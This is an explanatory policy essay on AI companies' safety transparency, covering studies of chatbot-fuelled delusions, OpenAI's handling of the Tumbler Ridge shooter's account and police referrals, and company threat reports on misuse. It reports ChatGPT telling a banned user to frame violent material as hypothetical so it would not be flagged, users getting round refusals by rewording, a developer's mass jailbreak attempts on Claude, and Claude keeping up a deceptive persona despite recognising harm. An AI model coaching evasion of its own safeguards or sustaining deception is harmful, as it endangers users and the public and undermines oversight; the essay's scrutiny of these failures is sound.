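Because messages about suicide and violence are sensitive, two of the researchers read every one that the language model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicide flags (85%) but only 82 of 133 violence flags (62%). Violent messages were 64% more common than suicidal ones in the raw flags, but only 19% more common after this review. A company that publishes automated counts for several kinds of harm should therefore give the precision of each count (the share of flags that are correct), because a single overall figure would hide the differences between them.

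Precision also depends on who the users are, so a company can't measure it on conversations already known to be troubled and then apply the result to everybody. Among these 19 people, the model raised 51 false alarms about violence. If about half of the 391,562 messages came from users, that is roughly one false alarm in every 4,000 user messages. If violent thoughts were ten times rarer among ordinary users, the same number of messages would contain about 8 real cases, but the model would still raise about 51 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 62% to 14%.

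The researchers checked the other codes less thoroughly. Three people labelled each of 560 messages, half of them flagged by the model and half chosen at random. The model agreed with the majority 78% of the time. In the random half, it judged that 49 messages fit the code being tested, while the human majority judged that 25 did. Ten random messages per code are too few to correct any single result, but the test suggests that figures such as 15.5% and 21.2% are more likely to be too high than too low. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions that come from language models, which applies to their own results as well as to OpenAI's prevalence estimates.

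Two people supplied nearly half of all the messages, and one of them supplied 31%, so a few heavy users have a large influence on the totals. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. The participants were people willing and able to say that a chatbot had harmed them, so the sample would miss anyone who was too ill to take part or who still believed their delusion.

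The logs were also incomplete. When a user edits a message or asks for a new answer, ChatGPT's export file stores the alternatives as branches. The researchers kept one branch of each conversation and left out hidden system messages, which can affect the replies. For nine of the 19 people, they couldn't tell which model had written the replies. OpenAI could fill many of these gaps from its own records. It gave the project money and credits for using its models, but the logs came from the users.

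### Why short excerpts are not enough

Researchers can also use the transcripts to test whether newer chatbots would do better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the logs of 18 of the users. The researchers gave a newer model each excerpt up to a user message, scored its reply, then returned to the original transcript and did the same at the next user message. Every model therefore responded to the same user messages.

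The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of the scored replies. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, did so in 15.6%. But the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they reran the same excerpts with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the drop from 86.2%. The test also left out features of the live product, such as memory of earlier conversations, which may explain part of the gap between 86.2% and 50.3%.

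Longer excerpts gave worse results. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tested its chatbot only on short conversations, or published only short examples, would make it look safer than it is for people who talk to it at length, as Brooks did.

The researchers could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer excerpts, so they released only short ones, under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). Eight people had to check even these by hand after software had replaced names and other identifiers. Researchers who want the data must agree not to try to identify anyone, combine the data with other sources in ways that could reveal identities, or pass the files on. The agreement also forbids using the data for insurance, job screening or police profiling, and Stanford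 can end a researcher's access for breaking these terms.

These terms are a reasonable starting point for a company that wants to share transcripts, but approved users receive copies of the files, so the terms depend on researchers keeping their word. Longer conversations would be safer in a data clean room like the one Nicholas suggested.

### The case for sharing borderline conversations

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include both confirmed harm and worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. Moore and colleagues also want companies to publish the results of their safety experiments, whether flattering or not.

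The second kind of case matters because nobody can tell which features of a conversation predict harm by studying only conversations that ended badly. Suppose researchers have 100 conversations that harmed the user and 100 that looked similar but ended well. They count how often the chatbot praised the user as a genius and how often it claimed to understand the user better than anyone else could. (These numbers are invented.)

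| Chatbot's behaviour | Conversations that ended in harm | Similar conversations that ended well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised the user as a genius | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 1.06 |
| Claimed a unique understanding of the user | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 8 |

The claim of unique understanding is a better warning sign than praise because it is eight times as common in harmful conversations as in those that end well. Praise is nearly as common in conversations that end well, so it predicts almost nothing. Without that second group for comparison, praise would look like the better sign because it appears in 90 of the harmful conversations. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses partly to make this kind of comparison.

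Moore and colleagues had only transcripts from users who were harmed. They found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Their definition includes restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do and which happened in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Without similar conversations that ended well, they can't show that sycophancy separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones. They acknowledge that several of their codes also fit ordinary conversations, and that their list of codes describes what happened to these users but can't be used to identify a delusional conversation.

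Comparing harmed users' transcripts with random conversations would show researchers only that the topics differ, since almost any mention of consciousness or destiny would look dangerous beside requests for recipes and computer code. It would be better to compare a harmed user with someone who also spent weeks on a grand theory of mathematics, asked whether it was real and then dropped it. Researchers could look for the point at which the two conversations diverged, such as the chatbot's first answer to a request for a reality check. The early messages may reveal little, because people often start with ordinary tasks. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals, and more than half had first come to the chatbot for practical work, according to Tech Policy Press.

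A good warning sign still wouldn't justify drastic action against an individual user. If one in every 10,000 of these conversations ended in harm, the risk would be about eight in 10,000 among those with the claim of unique understanding. That might be enough reason to change the chatbot's reply or suggest a break, but more than 99.9% of the users flagged would not be harmed. The estimate also depends on the assumed overall rate of one in 10,000. Researchers can't get that rate from the two groups of 100, so they would still need the company's count of all such conversations.

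Companies also rarely learn what happened to a user after a borderline conversation. If ten of the 100 users who seemed to be fine had come to harm, and their conversations resembled the other harmful ones, the ratio of 8 would fall to 4.7. The warning sign would still be visible, but a weaker one might disappear. Patient records could settle some cases if users let researchers see them.

Companies would also have to decide which borderline conversations to share. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes an earlier warning by Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A company could fill a repository with conversations in which its chatbot calmed somebody down. A random sample of all flagged conversations from a given month would prevent this, as long as the company couldn't change its flagging rules for that month. Moore and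 colleagues suggest that their tool could help find suitable cases, though they advise using it only for broad statistics or as a filter before people check the results. Staff would have to read more private conversations to do this checking, most of them by people who had come to no harm.

Those people have not agreed to share anything, either. Brooks and the 19 participants knew that something had gone wrong and chose to hand over their transcripts, whereas a borderline user may not know that the company flagged the conversation. Researchers could ask for permission and ask how the user is doing in the same message. But some users would refuse or never answer, and if those who were still unwell were the least likely to reply, the comparison group would look healthier than it was. Users would also learn from the request that somebody had been reading their chats, which could alarm a person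 who already feared being watched, as three of the 19 participants did.

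## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's referrals to police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for violent content. Some employees had wanted to warn the police, but the company decided against it. Most of the argument since then has been about that decision. Outsiders have even less information for judging OpenAI's other decisions about whether to warn the police, because few of them make the news.

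### From the ban to the shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some of them saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The company closed the account but did not report it to the police. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that reporting it would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

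Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this.

After police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered her second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave the account to the police but did not tell the public what was in it. Mark Follman, an editor at the magazine Mother Jones, read large parts of both accounts and gave the first public description of them in September. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises what he found. When Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, it explained why OpenAI had flagged her messages and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical, so that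 it would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT refused some of her requests, but she got round this by repeating or rewording them, in one case by adding the word "hypothetically". On the day of the attack, she asked it at what times school shootings happen.

Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a second media report, in November, which alleged that ChatGPT had also advised her on 3D-printed weapons accessories. None of this information comes from OpenAI, which declined to answer Follman's questions. Follman's article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

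Follman asked OpenAI whether its software had ever flagged the second account. If it had, either nobody read the flag in time or a reviewer again decided not to call the police. If it hadn't, the software missed a user whom OpenAI had already banned for violent content, possibly because she followed the chatbot's advice. These failures need different remedies, and OpenAI could say which one occurred without releasing any of the chats.

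### What OpenAI and Canadian officials did next

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI executives to a meeting in Ottawa on February 24. The ministers who attended said they were disappointed with what they heard. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter saying that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She mentioned the human review but not the disagreement among staff. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible so that it could report a user who had not spelled out a plan, and that under the new criteria it would report the June account to the police.

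O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of how sensitive the software is to possible violence. She committed OpenAI to "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but did not say what it would publish.

O'Leary wrote that experts had helped to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the change came before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about exactly when the criteria changed. The date matters because a company that loosens its criteria can review cases it decided under the old ones. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans for violence in this way, by O'Leary's account it would have reported Van Rootselaar while she was still alive.

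*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. In March, after the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to a review of "previously flagged cases", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Global News reported that OpenAI would refer any that met the new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The number of decisions that changed would be the best available measure of how far the threshold had moved, but OpenAI did not include it when it described its review process in April.

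Altman apologised that month to the people of Tumbler Ridge, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Global News' *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police* (2026). DW reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

The wording of the threshold has hardly changed. OpenAI required a "credible and imminent" risk in 2025 and an "imminent and credible" one in April 2026, yet it says it would now make the opposite decision about the same conversations. Outsiders therefore learn little from the published rule about how OpenAI applies it. They would learn more from anonymised cases on both sides of the threshold, with the reasons for each decision. Such cases might show some users how to stay below the threshold, but if Follman is right, users could already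 learn that from ChatGPT.

### Telling the police and telling the public

A company can refer users to the police without publishing data, and vice versa, though the debate over Tumbler Ridge often merges the two. A referral gives the police one person's name while there may still be time to act, whereas published figures name nobody and usually come out months later. Even if OpenAI referred ten times as many people, the public might not learn whether it had picked the right ones. Publishing every count it holds might not prevent an imminent attack.

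Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for more publication and against a lower bar for police referrals. He accepts that in hindsight reporting the account would have been better than only banning it. But he thinks that regulating what a chatbot tells people is very different from making companies watch what people write and report more of it. If the bar is too low, innocent users could face police investigations or worse. A reporting rule would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies store people's emails, text messages and documents too. In his view, the case exposed a lack of transparency so severe that a minister had to call in executives to learn their safety policies. He would require companies to publish those policies, including the standard for escalating a case, and to report each year how many disclosures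 they make to police and governments.

Eby wants a national minimum threshold for reporting to the police. He told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. Canadian privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour, as Global News notes, so in June 2025 OpenAI alone decided whether to report. A common minimum would also stop users from moving to whichever company was least likely to call the police.

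Geist's yearly totals would not have exposed the June decision, because the account would have appeared as one ban among many. He is also open to part of what Eby wants, saying governments should help write uniform standards if the published ones turn out to be too strict. He and Eby differ mainly over whether to require more reporting before anyone has seen how the present system works.

That depends partly on numbers that only the companies have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 8,000 users for violent content in a quarter, and 60 of them really are dangerous. It refers 200 of the 8,000 to the police, including 50 of the dangerous ones, so the police hear about three harmless people for each dangerous one. If a new law made OpenAI refer everyone it banned, the police would also hear about the other ten dangerous users and 7,790 more harmless people, or 779 for each extra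 dangerous one. Lowering the threshold for referral only slightly would add far fewer harmless people for each extra dangerous one, if reviewers are any good at ranking cases, because OpenAI would be adding the most worrying of the remaining cases.

The harm a referral can do also depends on what happens to the person afterwards. A short visit from a local officer is easier to justify on weak evidence than an arrest. A milder step is to warn parents. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

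Geist is right that the figures should come first, since nobody can choose a sensible minimum without knowing roughly how many people would be referred to the police under it. But this needn't delay a law by a year, because a government could demand the figures in confidence before the first public report.

A duty to report would also make publication more necessary. The parents of Maya Gebala, a girl whom Van Rootselaar critically injured, sued OpenAI in March, and more lawsuits followed. Somebody who is mistakenly investigated for a few weeks is less likely to sue, and may never learn that the tip came from OpenAI. Companies therefore already have a reason to refer too many people, and penalties for missing a threat would strengthen it. Without published outcomes, it would be hard to tell when they were referring too many.

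### The April account and the October figure

On April 28, 2026, OpenAI published its fullest description of how it handles possible violence. Van Rootselaar's account, banned in June 2025, had gone through the steps it describes, from automated flag to human review and ban. The company says that after a ban it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, which failed with Van Rootselaar. It says it assesses the most serious cases with "structured criteria", but it did not publish the criteria, any counts, or a target for how quickly staff should review a possible threat to other people. It later set such a target for alerts to a suicidal user's trusted contact. The description partly meets the first half of Geist's proposal, which is to publish policies.

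The second half calls for numbers, and OpenAI released one on October 30. It had made "over 200" referrals between July and September, and these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo looked for the details that would support this claim and found almost none. The post leaves out:

- outcomes, such as how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge;
- the countries and agencies that received the referrals;
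- the number of users or conversations from which they came;
- a figure for any earlier quarter;
- the measures that OpenAI will report in future.

Without an earlier figure, it is impossible to tell how much Tumbler Ridge changed OpenAI's practice. If OpenAI made 20 referrals in the spring of 2025, 200 would be a drastic change, but if it made 180, the more flexible criteria have had little effect.

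OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals work. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a man in Brazil whom police had already released on August 13, after 54 days in custody. That means he was arrested around June 20, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began, and he can't be one of the 200. Even if both cases were clear successes, two cases chosen by the company would be weak evidence about the rest.

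The first edition of OpenAI's six-monthly Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and other safety problems, and how effective its safeguards are. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans, or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. It has promised only to "share meaningful findings", and can decide which findings are meaningful.

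If OpenAI chooses its measures after seeing the results, people may suspect it of picking the flattering ones. It could avoid that suspicion by publishing the list before the period ends on December 31 and keeping the same list in later editions.

The measures should cover the new safeguards from the same post. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, and Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that this applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". If the safeguard works as described, adding "hypothetically" to a request should no longer get a user more detail. OpenAI could test this by sending requests like Van Rootselaar's to the new version, then publish how often it still answers them.

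### A farmer in Brazil

The man in the Brazilian story is a 36-year-old farmer from the state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of planning, over two months of conversations with ChatGPT, to attack police officers and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. When the police released him, he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

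Nobody has shown whether the farmer meant what he wrote. If he did, the referral may have saved a child's life, but otherwise he lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son over things he had typed to a chatbot. Either way, OpenAI counts him the same in its total.

The lawyer may be wrong that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the chat, because the file passed through agencies in two countries and either could have left out ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, the omission is serious, because without the replies it can be hard to tell whether a user who types "yes, and then what?" is developing his own plan or playing along with a story the chatbot suggested. In transcripts from 19 harmed users that researchers analysed, chatbots encouraged or assisted violence after a third of the messages that expressed violent thoughts. Replies like these could help the farmer's defence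 and would also be evidence against OpenAI's product, so the company should not be the one to decide whether to leave them out.

The public also learned about the chatbot's part in the Tumbler Ridge case indirectly. In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI described what the user had done wrong but not what ChatGPT had said to her. A safety report that counted only users' violations would have the same gap. For each referral, OpenAI could record whether ChatGPT's responses had broken the company's rules, and publish the total number that had.

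### How much the review team can read

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of messages to review and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One former worker, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

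*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Any count of flags from that period would therefore have included no such cases, however many there were.

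If the software flagged one user in 10,000 each week, 900 million users would produce 90,000 flags. At five minutes each, reading them would take roughly 7,500 hours, a full week's work for nearly 190 people.

A company with too few reviewers can let flags go unread for longer, or it can make the software less sensitive so it produces fewer flags. The second choice is harder for outsiders to notice because the backlog disappears and the company can truthfully say its staff read every flag. O'Leary's promise to reassess the software's thresholds would mean more if OpenAI also announced each change and estimated its effect on the number of flags.

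### Figures that would let outsiders judge the threshold

Six counts would make a reasonable start. The table extends the invented quarter with 8,000 bans and assumes that OpenAI banned everyone it referred.

| Count | Invented figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged for violence | 400,000 | How widely the software searches |
| Flagged accounts that a person reviewed | 100,000 | Whether the team keeps up |
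| Bans | 8,000 | How often reviewers find a serious breach |
| Referrals to police | 200 | How high the bar is: 2.5% of bans |
| Threats that police confirmed | 30, with 100 unfounded and 70 unresolved | How often referrals are right |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 100 of 1,000 appeals | How often reviewers are wrong |

In this example, staff have read only a quarter of the flags. OpenAI's April description implies that staff assess every flagged account, so it would be important news if the share they actually read were well below 100%.

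OpenAI would need to report outcomes carefully because many cases stay open for months. Between 15% and 50% of the referrals would have been right, depending on how many of the 70 unresolved threats turned out to be real. A company that left out the unresolved cases would report 23%, which looks more certain than it is. The farmer's case would also count as unresolved, since he is free under restrictions and denies the accusation. OpenAI would also depend on police forces in many countries to tell it what they found, and it should publish how often they don't.

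Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. At least 1.25% of the bans were wrong, since 100 were reversed, but the true share would be 10% if users who never appealed were just as likely to have a good case as those who did. OpenAI lets people appeal against "enforcement decisions" but doesn't mention appeals against referrals to police. The appeal figures would therefore leave out wrongful referrals, which do the most damage.

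None of the six counts would have revealed the June 2025 mistake. In the example, Van Rootselaar's account would be among the 7,800 that OpenAI banned but did not refer to police. Only ten of those users are dangerous, so outside experts who read 500 of the cases at random would, on average, find fewer than one of them. The experts could still check whether staff had applied the company's criteria consistently, and count how often they themselves would have called the police.

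A more direct approach would start from the attacks. After police named Van Rootselaar, OpenAI searched its records and found the second account. It could do the same whenever police identify someone who has carried out a serious attack, and publish how many of these people had used ChatGPT, how many it had flagged or banned, and how many it had reported beforehand. The numbers would be small, and the company would miss anyone who had used a false name, but the data would include failures to report an attacker beforehand, the kind of error that led to the demands for change.

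However, publishing small numbers can identify people. If OpenAI reported one referral in a country for a quarter when local newspapers covered one such arrest, readers would know who had been referred. For countries with only a few cases, OpenAI could publish regional totals and give the national figures to the regulator.

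## Company reports on criminal and state misuse

OpenAI has written at length about spies, scammers and propagandists who use ChatGPT, in threat reports it has published since February 2024, but it publishes almost nothing about the users it refers to the police for violence. Anthropic publishes similar threat reports about Claude. Each report is a set of case studies that the company chose. The reports show how people misuse chatbots, but not how often they do it or how much misuse the companies miss.

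### How an investigation becomes a case study

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven operations. One investigation began with a lead from Meta. Investigators look for related accounts using clues such as the language of the prompts and the hours when the users are active. They also search the internet for text that matches ChatGPT's output. OpenAI bans the accounts and describes each case under four headings: who was behind it, how they behaved, what they asked the model to produce, and what effect it had. For influence operations, which covertly try to sway public opinion, it usually rates the effect from 1 to 6 on a published scale.

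OpenAI gives most operations a nickname and names the likely country, the front companies, the fake experts and some of the targets. It does not name the account holders. In screenshots, it redacted details from the scammers' documents and blurred comments by people not involved in the operation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more technical detail, including web addresses and servers that some operators used, which other companies can block. In five biological cases, Anthropic withheld the countries and research institutions because the users were working scientists and it did not accuse them of intending harm. It said it also withheld the specific biological agents, but three of the case studies name a virus or a family of viruses.

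Both companies also pass findings to governments and other companies, but they are often vague about whom they told. OpenAI said it had informed "the relevant authorities" about two operations it exposed in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Readers can't tell from this which authorities OpenAI informed or whether those authorities acted.

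### A smear campaign and a network of dating apps

One of the accounts in OpenAI's February report belonged to a person with links to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

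The status report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on several websites. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. In other status reports, the user described 300 operators in one province and a long list of tactics against dissidents. OpenAI matched some of these claims to real posts, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, but wrote that it could not prove or disprove all of them.

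In a table of statistics, the Takaichi request would appear as one refusal, as if the safeguard had stopped the plan. Readers learned otherwise only because the user came back and OpenAI reported what happened next.

Anthropic reported a fraud in which a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude played about three quarters of the people users could meet. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Real workers handled the video calls. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, so neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any single conversation. A company that counted harmful conversations by judging each one separately could have classed nearly all of these as harmless.

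Anthropic also reported that its own model, Claude, stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that investigators sampled. In a few, Claude's reasoning showed that it had recognised the harm, including some with people who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about ChatGPT's responses in the conversations that the company referred to the police.

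### What readers have learned

Operators often use several companies' models. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies to its workers, and a third model for pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Each company therefore sees only part of such an operation, and a user refused by one may turn to another.

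OpenAI's investigators have mostly found people adding AI to methods they already used. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a batch of tweets from a single prompt. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Audience size therefore probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. By contrast, in most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated much of the work. The companies may have different kinds of criminals among their users, or they may have chosen different kinds of cases to report.

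Some of the best evidence of misuse comes from office work done with chatbots. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) noted that the case revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the operators had also hired researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reported that Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's social media posts were and to pick targets for questioning or closer monitoring. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering any of this without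 the companies' records.

### What selected cases leave out

Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse." In the 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. That count depends not only on how many networks exist but also on how many investigators OpenAI employs and which cases it chooses to write about.

OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them, according to *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). This comparison understates the harm from scams, because one scammer can target hundreds of people.

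Anthropic came closer to giving a denominator for its biological cases. It searched 30 days of activity by institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reader who saw only the five case studies might have thought that most such research was alarming. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 efforts it considered worrying.

A larger dataset can still mislead if the company selected what went into it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. But Anthropic had picked these accounts because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques. The invented figures below show how the same rise could occur even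 if the hackers had not changed.

| Period | Accounts banned | Serious accounts among them | Serious accounts studied | Minor accounts studied | Serious share of those studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Next six months | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 120 | 56% |

In both periods, 20% of the banned accounts were serious. Investigators got better at documenting serious cases and spent less time on minor ones. The rise may well be genuine, and the hackers' techniques also shifted towards later stages of an attack. Anthropic could help readers judge this by publishing the total number of hacking bans in each period and the share it was able to classify.

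Tips from other companies could help to estimate how many operations a company misses. Suppose OpenAI finds 50 operations in a year, and Meta independently finds 20 that used ChatGPT. If 12 of Meta's 20 were already on OpenAI's list, OpenAI would have caught about 60% of all operations, for a total of about 83 (50 ÷ 0.6). The 60% is probably too high, since both companies are likely to catch the clumsiest operators. The estimate would still be better than none, and OpenAI would only have to record whether it already knew about each operation when the tip arrived.

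OpenAI can also have a stake in the cases it selects. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of which criticised American data centres for raising electricity prices. OpenAI connected the other to accounts spreading false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. The activity drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI rated it at the bottom of its scale. The campaigns may deserve attention anyway, but OpenAI needs data centres and chose to devote a whole report to foreign campaigns against its interests.

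### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received detailed instructions. OpenAI's recent threat reports had not covered this kind of misuse. Biology and terrorism experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI had banned the users but had not told the authorities. *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (CybersecAsia, 2026) notes that no US federal law required it to do so.

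The Journal's sources, who included current and former employees of AI companies, also described disagreements over how cautious the models should be. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI lowered its internal risk rating for GPT-5 in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers.

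OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers such users to the police when it finds a credible, real-world danger. It also said it designs its models to decline harmful requests and can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. These statements don't contradict the main facts in the story.

OpenAI's February and June reports describe nine operations, none of which involves poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, adds two more influence operations. The omission may be innocent, since the threat reports mostly cover organised groups and the users who asked about poisons or biological weapons may have been unconnected individuals. But a reader relying on the reports to learn how people misuse ChatGPT would not have known about these questions or the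 answers.

The press account has gaps too. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they arrived over the year since then. "Hundreds" is also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. If 300 out of 900 million users asked, that is one in three million, and some may have been novelists, students or people testing the safeguards. OpenAI may have been right that none was dangerous enough to report. It could have let the public assess this by publishing how many users asked, how many got a substantive answer, and how many it banned or referred.

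*AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) is an AI-written entry on the Journal's story that appeared within a day in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Public records like this will miss anything that neither companies nor their employees disclose.

In September, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had yet published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's five case studies show that a company can describe such activity without giving instructions.

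### Does publication help wrongdoers?

Criminals can read threat reports, and some may learn how to avoid the next ban. How much they learn depends on what the company publishes. Anthropic studied 832 hacking accounts and found that 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. That number is useful for deciding which safeguards to improve, but it doesn't help anyone write the software or hide from Anthropic.

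A detection rule is much more useful to a wrongdoer. If a company announced that it reviews an account after five requests on a forbidden subject, careful users would stop at four. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is more useful still, because finding one takes work. In one of Anthropic's cases, an AI developer that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning to train its own model tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the developer used the few techniques that worked in a larger attack. Publishing one of the successful prompts would have spared other attackers that search.

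Case studies fall in between. Anthropic disclosed that weapons developers had split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. This might teach a beginner the tactic, though experienced operators already know it. Other companies also need to know about it, because they would have to look across sessions to detect it. Anthropic can disclose the tactic without publishing the wording of the requests or the exact signs that exposed the users.

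Operators also learn a lot from being caught. The platform that served life scientists was back within days of Anthropic's ban. Its developer had already built a test to make sure that requests Claude would refuse went to another model, and so would have learned very little from reading about the ban afterwards.

### Telling those affected first

Computer security researchers have long had an answer to this objection. When they find a flaw in a program, they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and publish afterwards. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. The deadline matters because a company that could delay publication indefinitely would have less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

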